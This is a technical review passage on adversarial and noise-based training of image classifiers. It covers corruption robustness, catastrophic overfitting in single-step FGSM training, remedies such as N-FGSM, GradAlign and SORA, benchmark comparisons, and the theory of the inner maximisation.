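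Scores on ImageNet-C also depend on the file format. The published images are JPEG files, and compression changes the noise in them slightly. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained network on the most severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise directly but 10% on the published files.

Rusak and colleagues found that training on well-tuned Gaussian noise helps with unseen corruptions. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) and *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) still cite older findings that training on particular distortions does not help with unseen ones. Rusak and colleagues note that the best-known negative result, by Geirhos and colleagues, came from much more severe noise.

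All of these comparisons between noise and adversarial training used convolutional networks, so they are weaker evidence about vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and about large pretrained models. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* cites evidence that fine-tuning a model pretrained on a large dataset can make it substantially more robust to changed conditions than training from scratch. Such a model may have less to gain from either method. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tunes a transformer on common corruptions (Gaussian noise or blur) at set severities, so despite its title it does not test the inner maximisation on transformers.

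### Why fog and contrast get worse

Both methods lower accuracy on fog and low contrast, even in the best rows of the CIFAR-10 table. Ford and colleagues found that accuracy on the most severe contrast change was 85.7% for the ordinary network, 55.3% after PGD training and 19.4% after training on noise of up to 0.1.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains this by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the image, as brightness does across a clear sky, and high-frequency patterns change from one pixel to the next. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it obscures the faint high-frequency detail first. Fog and contrast changes mainly affect the low frequencies.

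Ordinary networks rely heavily on fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained one on ImageNet pictures with only the high frequencies left, and it was right more than half the time, although people could see almost nothing in them. Noise makes such detail unreliable, so a network trained on noisy images has to use the coarse structure instead, and any corruption of that structure then does more damage.

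To test this, they added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an ℓ2 length of 4, and recorded the error rate at each frequency. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training made networks much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. On random noise limited to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the other two.

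Because of this trade-off, adversarial training can look better or worse than ordinary training depending on the score. In these experiments, average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 77% for ordinary training, 83% for noise training and 81% for adversarial training. Another common score, the mean corruption error, divides the error rate on each corruption by that of a baseline network before averaging. With the ordinary network as the baseline at 100, noise training scored 98 and adversarial training 108, where lower is better. This score gives more weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. On brightness changes, for example, adversarial training raised the error rate from 5% to 13%, which counts as a 2.6-fold increase.

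Training on low-frequency noise can reduce accuracy on fog, so frequency is not the whole explanation. When Yin and colleagues trained on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies, which carry little of a natural image, but not the low frequencies that carry most of it.

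Training on more varied images avoids much of the trade-off. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast edits from AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image edits, and it still reached 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 95% on both fog and contrast. An inner search can improve such methods further. Kireev and colleagues combined AugMix with a one-step search for latent perturbations, which change the network's internal activations at several layers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 88.6% for the strongest version of AugMix to 89.6%.

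### Gradients that people can recognise

PGD training has a side effect that seems unrelated to corruptions. If you repeatedly change any photograph's pixels along the gradient that raises a PGD-trained network's score for "terrier", a terrier begins to appear. Doing the same with an ordinary network makes the photograph grainy.

Training with noise can produce the same effect. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) used a ResNet-50 trained with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5) and no adversarial training. They took 300 gradient steps within an ℓ2 distance of 40, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step, and the resulting images clearly resembled the target classes. A network trained with the inner search of Salman and colleagues produced images of about the same quality.

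The averaging makes it hard to tell how much of the effect comes from noise training. Using one noisy copy per step made the images only slightly less developed, but each step used fresh noise, so 300 steps still averaged over many draws. Kaur and colleagues also judged the images by eye.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, replaced this judgement with a measurement. They used a diffusion model to estimate which pixel changes would make an image more typical of its class, and scored how similar a classifier's gradient looked to those changes. On CIFAR-10, they compared randomised smoothing, a gradient penalty and PGD training in the ℓ2 norm. With all three, the similarity first rose and then fell as training put more weight on robustness.

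Their explanation is that robust training makes a network less sensitive in every direction, but the need to classify correctly preserves its sensitivity to realistic changes, such as a different ear shape. The remaining gradient therefore points towards realistic images. If the pressure for robustness is too strong, the network loses that sensitivity too, and its accuracy drops sharply. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) supports the link with noise through a theorem that derives a gradient-alignment objective from the noise-training loss. Yin and colleagues suggest more simply that the gradients from adversarial training may look meaningful because they contain a larger share of low frequencies.

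Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that training classifiers directly to have recognisable gradients also made them significantly more robust to attack. But recognisable gradients can't reliably rank networks by robustness, because Srinivas and colleagues found that the most robust networks they measured had less recognisable gradients than moderately robust ones.

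## Can a random start and one gradient step replace many steps?

PGD training makes a network robust but takes several times as much computation as noise training, which leaves the network open to attack. Single-step adversarial training combines the two and is meant to give robustness with less computation than PGD training. It adds noise to the image, takes one gradient step, and trains the network on the result. Until 2020 most researchers thought one step was too weak, because networks trained with FGSM kept failing against PGD.

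In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that FGSM training works if each search starts from a random perturbation instead of zero. They got the idea from "free" adversarial training, an earlier method that uses one backward pass for both the weight update and the perturbation. Free training also takes full-size FGSM steps, yet its networks withstand PGD. Unlike FGSM training, it starts each search from the perturbation left over from the previous batch. A perturbation made for other images should be a poor guide to the new ones, so Wong and colleagues guessed that it helped only because it was not zero, and they tried a random one instead. Their method, FGSM from a random start, uses uniform noise and clips the perturbation to the budget.

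The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with a budget of 8/255. The attack took 50 PGD steps from each of ten random starts.

| Inner solver in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation, step 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
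| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues called the method as effective as PGD training because the published network of Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8%. But the PGD-trained network in the table, which used the same modern training schedule as the others, scored nearly five points higher than the best single-step network.

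Training was also faster for more than one reason. Reaching 45% accuracy took 6 minutes with one gradient step, compared with 83 hours for the original PGD code on the same hardware. But a cyclic learning rate and half-precision arithmetic cut PGD training to 17 minutes for the same accuracy, so the single step by itself made training less than three times as fast.

To rule out gradient masking, Wong and colleagues tested small digit classifiers with an exact solver. At a budget of 0.1, it verified 96.8% of test images as robust after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. Exact solvers were too slow for larger networks or for the budget of 0.3 used in training. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, single-step training reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD attack in 12 hours, while free training took 52 hours to reach 43.3%.

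### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to PGD grows normally for part of training and then vanishes, often within one epoch, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports such a collapse in a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, one gradient step had been almost as good as many, and the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

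A collapsed network correctly classifies the points that FGSM produces but makes errors nearby. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attacked one such network with FGSM steps of different lengths. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, so a step can pass over a region of errors and land on a point the network classifies correctly. The researchers call this epsilon overfitting. PGD takes shorter steps and finds the errors in between.

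Training rarely recovers from a collapse, because FGSM then returns harmless perturbations and the network in effect trains on clean images. Wong and colleagues partly rescued failing runs by checking PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopping when it dropped. For FGSM started from a zero perturbation, this gave 38.9% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy was only 71.1%, because training had ended early.

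### Shorter perturbations

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps by making the training perturbations more varied. FGSM from zero moves every pixel by exactly ε, so it only produces perturbations at the corners of the allowed box, while a random start also produces some inside it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running ten-step PGD training and moving each finished perturbation to a corner. The network reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so corners are enough if the solver finds damaging ones.

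They proposed instead that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. Where the noise and the gradient step point the same way, clipping cuts the total off at ε. Where they point in opposite directions, they partly cancel. For a step size α between 0 and 2ε, their lemma gives the expected squared length:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = d\Big(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}\Big)$$

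The perturbation from FGSM started at zero has squared length dε². For a random start with ε at 8/255 and the recommended α of 10/255, the formula gives 0.79dε², so a typical perturbation is about 11% shorter. The error of FGSM's straight-line approximation grows roughly with the squared length, so the random start reduces this error by about a fifth.

The formula also explains the collapse with a step of 16/255, where α is 2ε. A step that large moves every pixel to the edge of the box wherever it started, so the perturbation is again as long as FGSM's.

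If the perturbation's length is what matters, FGSM with a slightly shorter step should work without a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried a step of 7/255 from zero and got 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for the full step of 8/255. In all three cases, they stopped any run early if it began to collapse.

A random start lets FGSM training work at larger perturbation budgets but doesn't stop it from failing at still larger ones. Plain FGSM training worked for budgets up to 6/255 and training with a random start for budgets up to 9/255, but at 10/255 the random-start version also ended with zero robust accuracy. Even with early stopping, it reached only 22.2% robust accuracy at 16/255, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD. Shortening the step further is a poor remedy because the network then never trains on perturbations that use the whole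 budget.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore looked for a way to keep the loss nearly linear without shortening the step. FGSM solves the inner maximisation exactly if the loss gradient is the same everywhere in the box. They measured how close a network comes to this by its gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

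Here η is uniform noise in the box. The cosine is 1 if the gradients at the clean and noisy images point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the run that collapsed around epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

The same thing happened in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified pixel noise. Setting its weights to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Alignment is provably at least 0.5 in very wide single-layer networks with random initial weights, which helps explain why FGSM training always begins well.

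Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus this cosine to the training loss. It uses random noise only to test the shape of the loss, and the network still trains on ordinary FGSM examples. GradAlign prevented collapse at budgets as high as 32/255, but it requires gradients of gradients, which made training take about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

### Smoothing the loss

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*, explain the random start through optimisation theory. A gradient method can take larger steps on a smoother function, and averaging a function over random shifts makes it smoother. The smoothed inner problem is

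$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta+\varepsilon\xi,\,y)\big]$$

where each entry of ξ is uniform between −1 and 1 and the whole perturbation must stay within the budget. With a single draw of ξ and a single gradient step, this is FGSM from a random start. It smooths the loss during training, whereas randomised smoothing averages predictions at test time.

Chen and colleagues recorded how much each solver raised the loss during training. With the random start, the loss usually rose by about as much as with PGD. With FGSM started from zero, the perturbed images eventually had a lower loss than the clean ones, so the step had overshot. The largest curvature of the loss was also generally smaller at randomly perturbed images than at clean ones.

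Chen and colleagues regard the length explanation as a special case of theirs, since a nearly linear loss is also smooth. However, the two explanations imply different effects of stronger noise. If noise helps by smoothing the loss, more of it should allow a larger gradient step, whereas if it helps only by shortening the perturbation, noise that lengthens the perturbation should do harm.

Chen and colleagues kept the noise within the budget, so they did not test this directly. Their method, backward smoothing, finds more varied starting points within the same budget. It picks a random change to the network's output scores, then uses one gradient step to find an input perturbation that produces roughly that change. A second gradient step starts from there. They combined this with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images.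 The result was about as robust as TRADES with a multi-step solver and took about a third of the time. Finding the start takes a gradient step, so this is a two-step method, and its success is little evidence of what random noise can do alone.

They also repeated Wong and colleagues' training ten times with a standard learning-rate schedule. The best run reached 46.3% robust accuracy, but the average was 42.1% because many runs failed. A single good result with a random start is therefore weak evidence that the method is reliable.

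### More noise, no clipping

de Jorge and colleagues tried the stronger noise. Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as a change to the training image instead of a part of the attack:

1. Add uniform noise of up to 2ε to each pixel.
2. Compute the loss gradient at the noisy image and move every pixel by ε along its sign.
3. Train on the result without clipping it to the budget.

Omitting the clipping matters because clipping can undo the gradient step. Suppose the step would raise a pixel by ε. If the noise has already raised it by more than ε, clipping returns it to ε with or without the step. This happens to a quarter of the pixels when the noise ranges from −2ε to 2ε. Averaged over all pixels, clipping removes half of the step at this noise range, compared with a quarter when the noise ranges from −ε to ε. With more of the step removed, the perturbation is more like pure noise, and de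 Jorge and colleagues found that clipping reduced robustness more as the noise grew.

Without clipping, the perturbation's squared length averages 2.33dε² if the noise and the gradient's sign are independent, so it is about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's. According to the explanation by length, a longer perturbation should make collapse more likely, but this one prevented collapse in these experiments. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained and tested at the same budget.

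| Budget | FGSM | GradAlign | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 65.99% | 65.65% | 66.06% |
| 6/255 | 54.00% | 53.99% | 53.94% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 44.11% | 44.36% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 28.66% | 30.45% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 18.40% | 19.00% |

N-FGSM matched or slightly beat GradAlign at larger perturbation budgets with a third of the computation. At smaller budgets, where the noise is unnecessary, it matched plain FGSM.

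These results contradict the claim that noise helps only by shortening the perturbation, but they are compatible with the broader idea that FGSM needs a nearly linear loss. N-FGSM takes its gradient at the noisy image, and the step from there is no larger than FGSM's. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss surface around images stayed as regular after N-FGSM training as after GradAlign training. They suggest that strong noise has the same effect as an explicit penalty. This agrees with Bishop's analysis, in which doubling the range of the noise quadruples the penalty.

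The prediction from smoothing also held. With noise of up to ε and a step of 1.25ε, robust accuracy was 49.7%. With the same noise and a step of 1.5ε, it collapsed to zero, but stronger noise allowed longer steps without a collapse. The longer steps lowered clean accuracy, so de Jorge and colleagues kept the step at ε.

The amount of noise a network needs varies. The default of 2ε failed in a few settings, such as a wider network at 16/255, which needed 4ε. On ImageNet, plain FGSM did about as well as N-FGSM at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM collapsed to 0.08% accuracy under PGD, while the random start reached 16.5% and N-FGSM 17.1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen the opposite at that budget, where the random start collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not. They did not repeat their runs with different random seeds, so chance may explain the conflict.

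### Drift in the weights

Training logs usually record robustness once per epoch, too rarely to show how a collapse develops. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, November 2026) reports measurements taken every 100 batches during plain FGSM training. At each measurement, Pan saved the current weights and a running average of the weights over roughly the last 2,000 updates. All three runs, trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, collapsed between epochs 19 and 21.

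In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero. With averaged weights, accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46%. The collapse was not visible under three-step PGD, a weaker test, where accuracy rose to 86%.

The collapse affected some images earlier than others. Pan followed 1,000 validation images and found that those closest to being misclassified without any attack tended to lose robustness first. About 16% of the images that had been robust failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The order was similar in a second, independently trained network.

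Pan then asked whether the training loss could have signalled that anything was wrong. Write w for the current weights and w̄ for the average. The interpolation test evaluates networks on the straight line between them:

$$w(t)=\bar w+t\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

Pan did this for 12 pairs saved around the collapse, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line. On the lines that led to collapsed weights, accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its initial value, mostly after t had passed 0.6. A robust network can therefore become fragile along a path where the training loss hardly changes. Pan concludes that the loss does almost nothing to push the weights back towards robust values, so they can drift away.

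The loss is flat along this path because FGSM supplies the perturbations. With PGD as the inner solver, the loss would presumably rise steeply along the same path, and the training updates would oppose movement along it. Pan's result therefore describes, in terms of weights, the same inner-solver failure that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured through gradients. There is strong evidence that the drift does not show up in the loss, but weaker evidence about what causes it. Pan's theory assumes a random drift with no lasting direction, yet Pan acknowledges that the drift in plain FGSM training is biased and eventually moves the average too.

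The remedy is to reset the weights when accuracy under attack falls too far. After each epoch, a check measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on the 1,000 validation images. If it is more than 8 points below the best so far, the averaged weights replace the current ones. Pan combined this check with a single-step method that starts from random noise and penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images.

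Two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the guard collapsed and scored about 7.5% under AutoAttack. None of the four runs with the guard collapsed, and they averaged 50.45%. PGD training with averaged weights scores 50.49% under the same protocol but takes about twice as long. Pan's method scored higher than this PGD baseline on CIFAR-100 (27.15% against 26.90%) and Tiny-ImageNet (20.47% against 19.77%), but the guard was never triggered on those datasets, so the gains come from the underlying single-step method.

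Pan notes that four successful runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The result is also sensitive to the threshold. With the same random seed, accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.6% with a threshold of 8 points but 7.9% with a threshold of 10, because the guard triggered one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated. The guard gave little help to plain FGSM training, which reached only 38.3%.

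### Twenty methods under the same conditions

Most papers on single-step training use their own networks and schedules, so their results are hard to compare. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, April 2026) implements more than twenty methods in one codebase. Each method trained a ResNet-18 (or a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet) for 100 epochs, with the same optimiser and data augmentation and no outside data. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, with the standard deviation across three runs after the ±.

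| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 85.35% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 |
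| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 |

LIET, which Pan and Yao helped develop, is a single-step method that removes information about the label during training to prevent collapse. It came within half a point of the best PGD result and took 37% as long, while N-FGSM was 2.7 points behind and took 28% as long. The random start had a large standard deviation, which is consistent with the unreliability that Chen and colleagues found.

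The comparison with PGD depends heavily on weight averaging. N-FGSM beats PGD trained without averaging by more than three points, but the benchmark uses averaging for the single-step methods. Averaging added six points to PGD and took only about 1% more time. The fair comparison is therefore with PGD with averaging, in the last row of the table, which is still ahead.

The benchmark also understates how serious collapse is, because it keeps the checkpoint from each run with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images. This is sensible for someone who needs one usable network, but it can hide a collapse. Plain FGSM has a respectable score with little variation, although all three of Pan's runs with the same method and protocol collapsed by epoch 21. The score probably comes from weights saved before the collapse, which would also explain the low clean accuracy.

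Selection by ten-step PGD can also yield a collapsed network. ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 50.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD (standard deviation 3.5) but 32.5% under AutoAttack (standard deviation 25.3). At least one of its three selected networks seems to have been accurate under PGD but not under AutoAttack. Pan later found a collapsed checkpoint with 43.2% validation accuracy under ten-step PGD and 7.5% under AutoAttack.

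Results on the harder datasets were broadly similar for the methods in the table. On CIFAR-100, N-FGSM reached 24.86% under AutoAttack, LIET 26.64% and PGD with averaging 26.90%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, N-FGSM reached 18.79%, LIET 19.88% and PGD with averaging 19.77%, and LIET took 40% as long as PGD. Other methods transferred less well. For example, NuAT, another single-step method with an output penalty, scored 50.10% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100 and 10.20% on Tiny-ImageNet.

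### Adjusting the step during training

N-FGSM fixes the noise and step size in advance, and settings that work for one dataset may fail for another. SORA, which Teymourian and colleagues published in June 2026, adjusts the step size to the shape of the loss. It uses the gradient g at the noisy image, which gives the direction of the attack, and the gradient g′ at the perturbed image, which is a by-product of the weight update. Single-step training already computes these gradients or can obtain them with almost no extra computation.

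If the loss is linear, its slope along the attack direction is the same at both points. If the loss curves downwards, the slope at the perturbed image is smaller. SORA computes the fraction of the slope that remains:

$$v=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

A quadratic loss has a slope that changes at a constant rate, so one can estimate how far away the maximum is by extrapolating to the point where the slope reaches zero. This leads to the step size

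$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Big)$$

with α₀ fixed at 0.02 and α_max at 2ε. If v is 1 or more, SORA uses α_max. With a budget of 8/255, it takes a step of about 13/255 when 60% of the slope remains and about 5/255 when none does. To avoid additional passes, it keeps a running average of v and applies the result to the next batch. It then draws a separate step size for each pixel value, uniformly between zero and α*.

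On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest allowed step for almost all of training. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, its step size kept changing, and it reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack and 84.88% on clean images. N-FGSM reached 1.90% and 74.86% with its best published settings. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the earlier methods, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without doing much worse on other datasets. On 100 classes of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.56% under AutoAttack, compared with 15.52% for N-FGSM.

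In Teymourian and colleagues' experiments on PathMNIST, SORA's success depended mostly on the choice of step size, although they attribute much of it to varied perturbations. Accuracy under ten-step PGD was 45.6% for the full method, 45.4% without the random step sizes, and 17.2% without the adjusted step size. Both reduced versions kept the random start, so the experiment does not show how SORA would perform with no randomness.

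The cosine similarity between the same two gradients, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign, can also give an early warning. In one FGSM run, it started to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged. PertAlign is similar to gradient alignment but needs almost no additional computation.

### What the noise and the gradient step contribute

de Jorge and colleagues also varied the noise and the gradient step separately on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8/255, training with gradient steps of ε or more and no noise ended in collapse, and training with noise alone gave no significant robustness against larger attacks. The gradient step is therefore the source of the robustness. It finds a damaging direction among thousands of pixel values, which random draws almost never do. Noise keeps the loss smooth enough for that direction to remain damaging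 over the whole step.

Noise can prevent collapse in several ways. In N-FGSM it changes the training image, while in GradAlign it is used only to test the gradient. De Jorge and colleagues also avoided collapse at every budget they tested by multiplying the perturbation of Wong and colleagues by random factors between zero and one. Noise is not always necessary, since at a budget of 8/255, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no noise worked about as well as the random start.

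Noise also affects clean accuracy less than gradient steps of comparable size do. Strong noise is therefore a useful safeguard on CIFAR-10 with little loss of clean accuracy, but the PathMNIST results show that a fixed amount of noise can fail on unfamiliar data.

Additional gradient steps still help somewhat, and the gap between N-FGSM and ten-step PGD grows with the budget, probably because repeated steps have more to find in a larger box. But two-step PGD training also collapsed at large budgets in experiments by both de Jorge and colleagues and Andriushchenko and Flammarion. At budgets of up to 8/255 on the standard image datasets, the best single-step methods can replace PGD training with little or no loss of robustness, provided that the finished network is tested with AutoAttack or a similarly strong attack.

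## Does a more exact inner solver make a more robust model?

PGD only approximates the inner maximisation, so a solver that got closer to the true maximum might produce more robust networks. The usual theoretical argument for this rests on Danskin's theorem, which connects the worst perturbation of an input with the direction in which to change the weights.

### Danskin's theorem

Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss on one input, and let S*(θ) contain every perturbation that attains it. If the weights move in a direction γ, the theorem gives the rate at which φ changes:

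$$D_\gamma\varphi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}\ \gamma\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

When only one perturbation attains the maximum, the gradient of φ is the gradient of the loss at that perturbation, and a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers the worst-case loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the gradient at a poor solution to the inner maximisation is zero, so training cannot proceed.

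Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger corollary that a nonzero gradient at any one maximiser gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) showed that this is false when several perturbations tie for the maximum. The formula takes the largest rate of change over all of them, and a step that lowers the loss at one may raise it at another.

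Cevher's seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give the smallest counterexample. The model has one weight w and the loss is wδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |w|. At w = 0 every δ is a maximiser. The gradient with respect to w at δ = 1 is 1, so training would lower w, but any move away from w = 0 raises the worst-case loss.

The same thing can happen away from a minimum. Suppose a model has two weights, and two perturbations tie for the highest loss, with weight gradients (1, 3) and (1, −2). If training steps against the first gradient, the loss at the first perturbation falls at a rate of 10 while the loss at the second rises at a rate of 5, so the worst-case loss rises however small the step. A small step against (1, 0) would lower both losses.

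Exact ties should be rare, but near ties cause the same problem at practical step sizes. If the second loss in this example starts 0.01 below the first, any step larger than 0.002 times the gradient raises the worst-case loss. Near ties also seem common, since Cevher, like Mądry and colleagues, reports separate maxima with similar losses.

To fix this, Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several adversarial examples at once. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients. When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the direction of steepest descent is opposite to the shortest weighted average of their gradients. In the example above, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give the shortest average, (1, 0).

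On CIFAR-10, DDi training was more stable than PGD training, and robustness rose faster early on. These networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the statistics of each batch. On networks with batch normalisation and the usual ReLU activations, PGD training did better. Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory cannot explain why.

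One reason may be that a step can raise the loss and still improve the weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a version of the theorem for losses that are convex in the weights, where the gradient at any maximiser is a valid subgradient. A small step against a subgradient brings the weights closer to the best ones, even if the loss temporarily rises. Deep networks aren't convex, so this is only an analogy. Latorre and colleagues invalidate a proof that PGD training should work, but the evidence that it does work still stands.

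### How well PGD solves the problem, and when that matters

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a way to measure the quality of an inner solution without knowing the true maximum. Their first-order stationary condition (FOSC) asks how much more loss the perturbation could gain within the budget if the loss were linear from here on. With g for the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image x + δ, it is

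$$c=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1-\delta\cdot g$$

The first term is the most that any perturbation in the ℓ∞ box could gain along g, and the second is what the current perturbation has gained. With two pixels, a budget of 8, a gradient of (1, −2) and a perturbation of (8, −4), the first term is 24 and the second is 16, so c is 8. The first pixel is already at its limit, and moving the second from −4 to −8 would gain the remaining 8.

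A value of zero means that every pixel has moved as far as the box allows in the direction that raises the loss, or that the gradient has vanished. If the loss is concave over the box, c is an upper bound on how far the loss is below its true maximum. A neural network's loss isn't concave, so the bound doesn't apply, and a network with masked gradients can have a c near zero even though the attack has failed. On an ordinary PGD-trained network, though, Wang and colleagues found that perturbations with a lower c did more damage.

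They then varied the inner solver for an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. Final robustness barely changed between 10 and 40 PGD steps when each step was a sixth of the budget. Twelve such steps are enough to cross the whole perturbation box, so further steps add little. Step size mattered more. With 20 steps, networks were most robust when trained with steps of a half or a quarter of the budget, and least robust with steps of an eighth.

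When Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, the final network was more robust, and the perturbations PGD produced late in training were better converged. They suggest that training on very hard examples too early may stop a network from learning useful features.

Their "dynamic" method turns this into a schedule. PGD stops working on an image once c drops below a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and falls to zero by epoch 100. Early epochs therefore use weak perturbations and need fewer gradient steps, while the last ones use the strongest PGD can find. They compared it with standard PGD training and with an earlier curriculum that increases the number of PGD steps.

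| Training of the eight-layer network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Increasing number of steps | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| Dynamic | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |

Most of the benefit is in clean accuracy. The gain under the C&W attack is less than one point, and on a much wider network it was about half a point (47.27% against 46.8%). Differences this small could be chance. The gain from the schedule also shrank as the budget fell to 2/255. Wang and colleagues note that the inner problem is easier at that budget.

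Wang and colleagues also proved a convergence result. If PGD brings c below some tolerance on every image, the average squared gradient of the worst-case loss falls to a floor proportional to that tolerance. This supports the idea that a better inner solution gives a better outer one. But the proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave over each box, which allows only one maximiser per image. That assumption excludes the case Latorre and colleagues worry about and conflicts with the many separate maxima that PGD finds in practice.

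### Exact attacks on linear models

For a linear classifier with weights w and a label y of +1 or −1, the worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ box of radius ε is −yε sign(w). In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) used this exact solution in two training procedures and got opposite results.

The first procedure alternates. It perturbs the training data as badly as possible for the current classifier, fits a new classifier to the perturbed data, and repeats. The second puts the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimises that directly:

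$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ 1-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

Here λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights.

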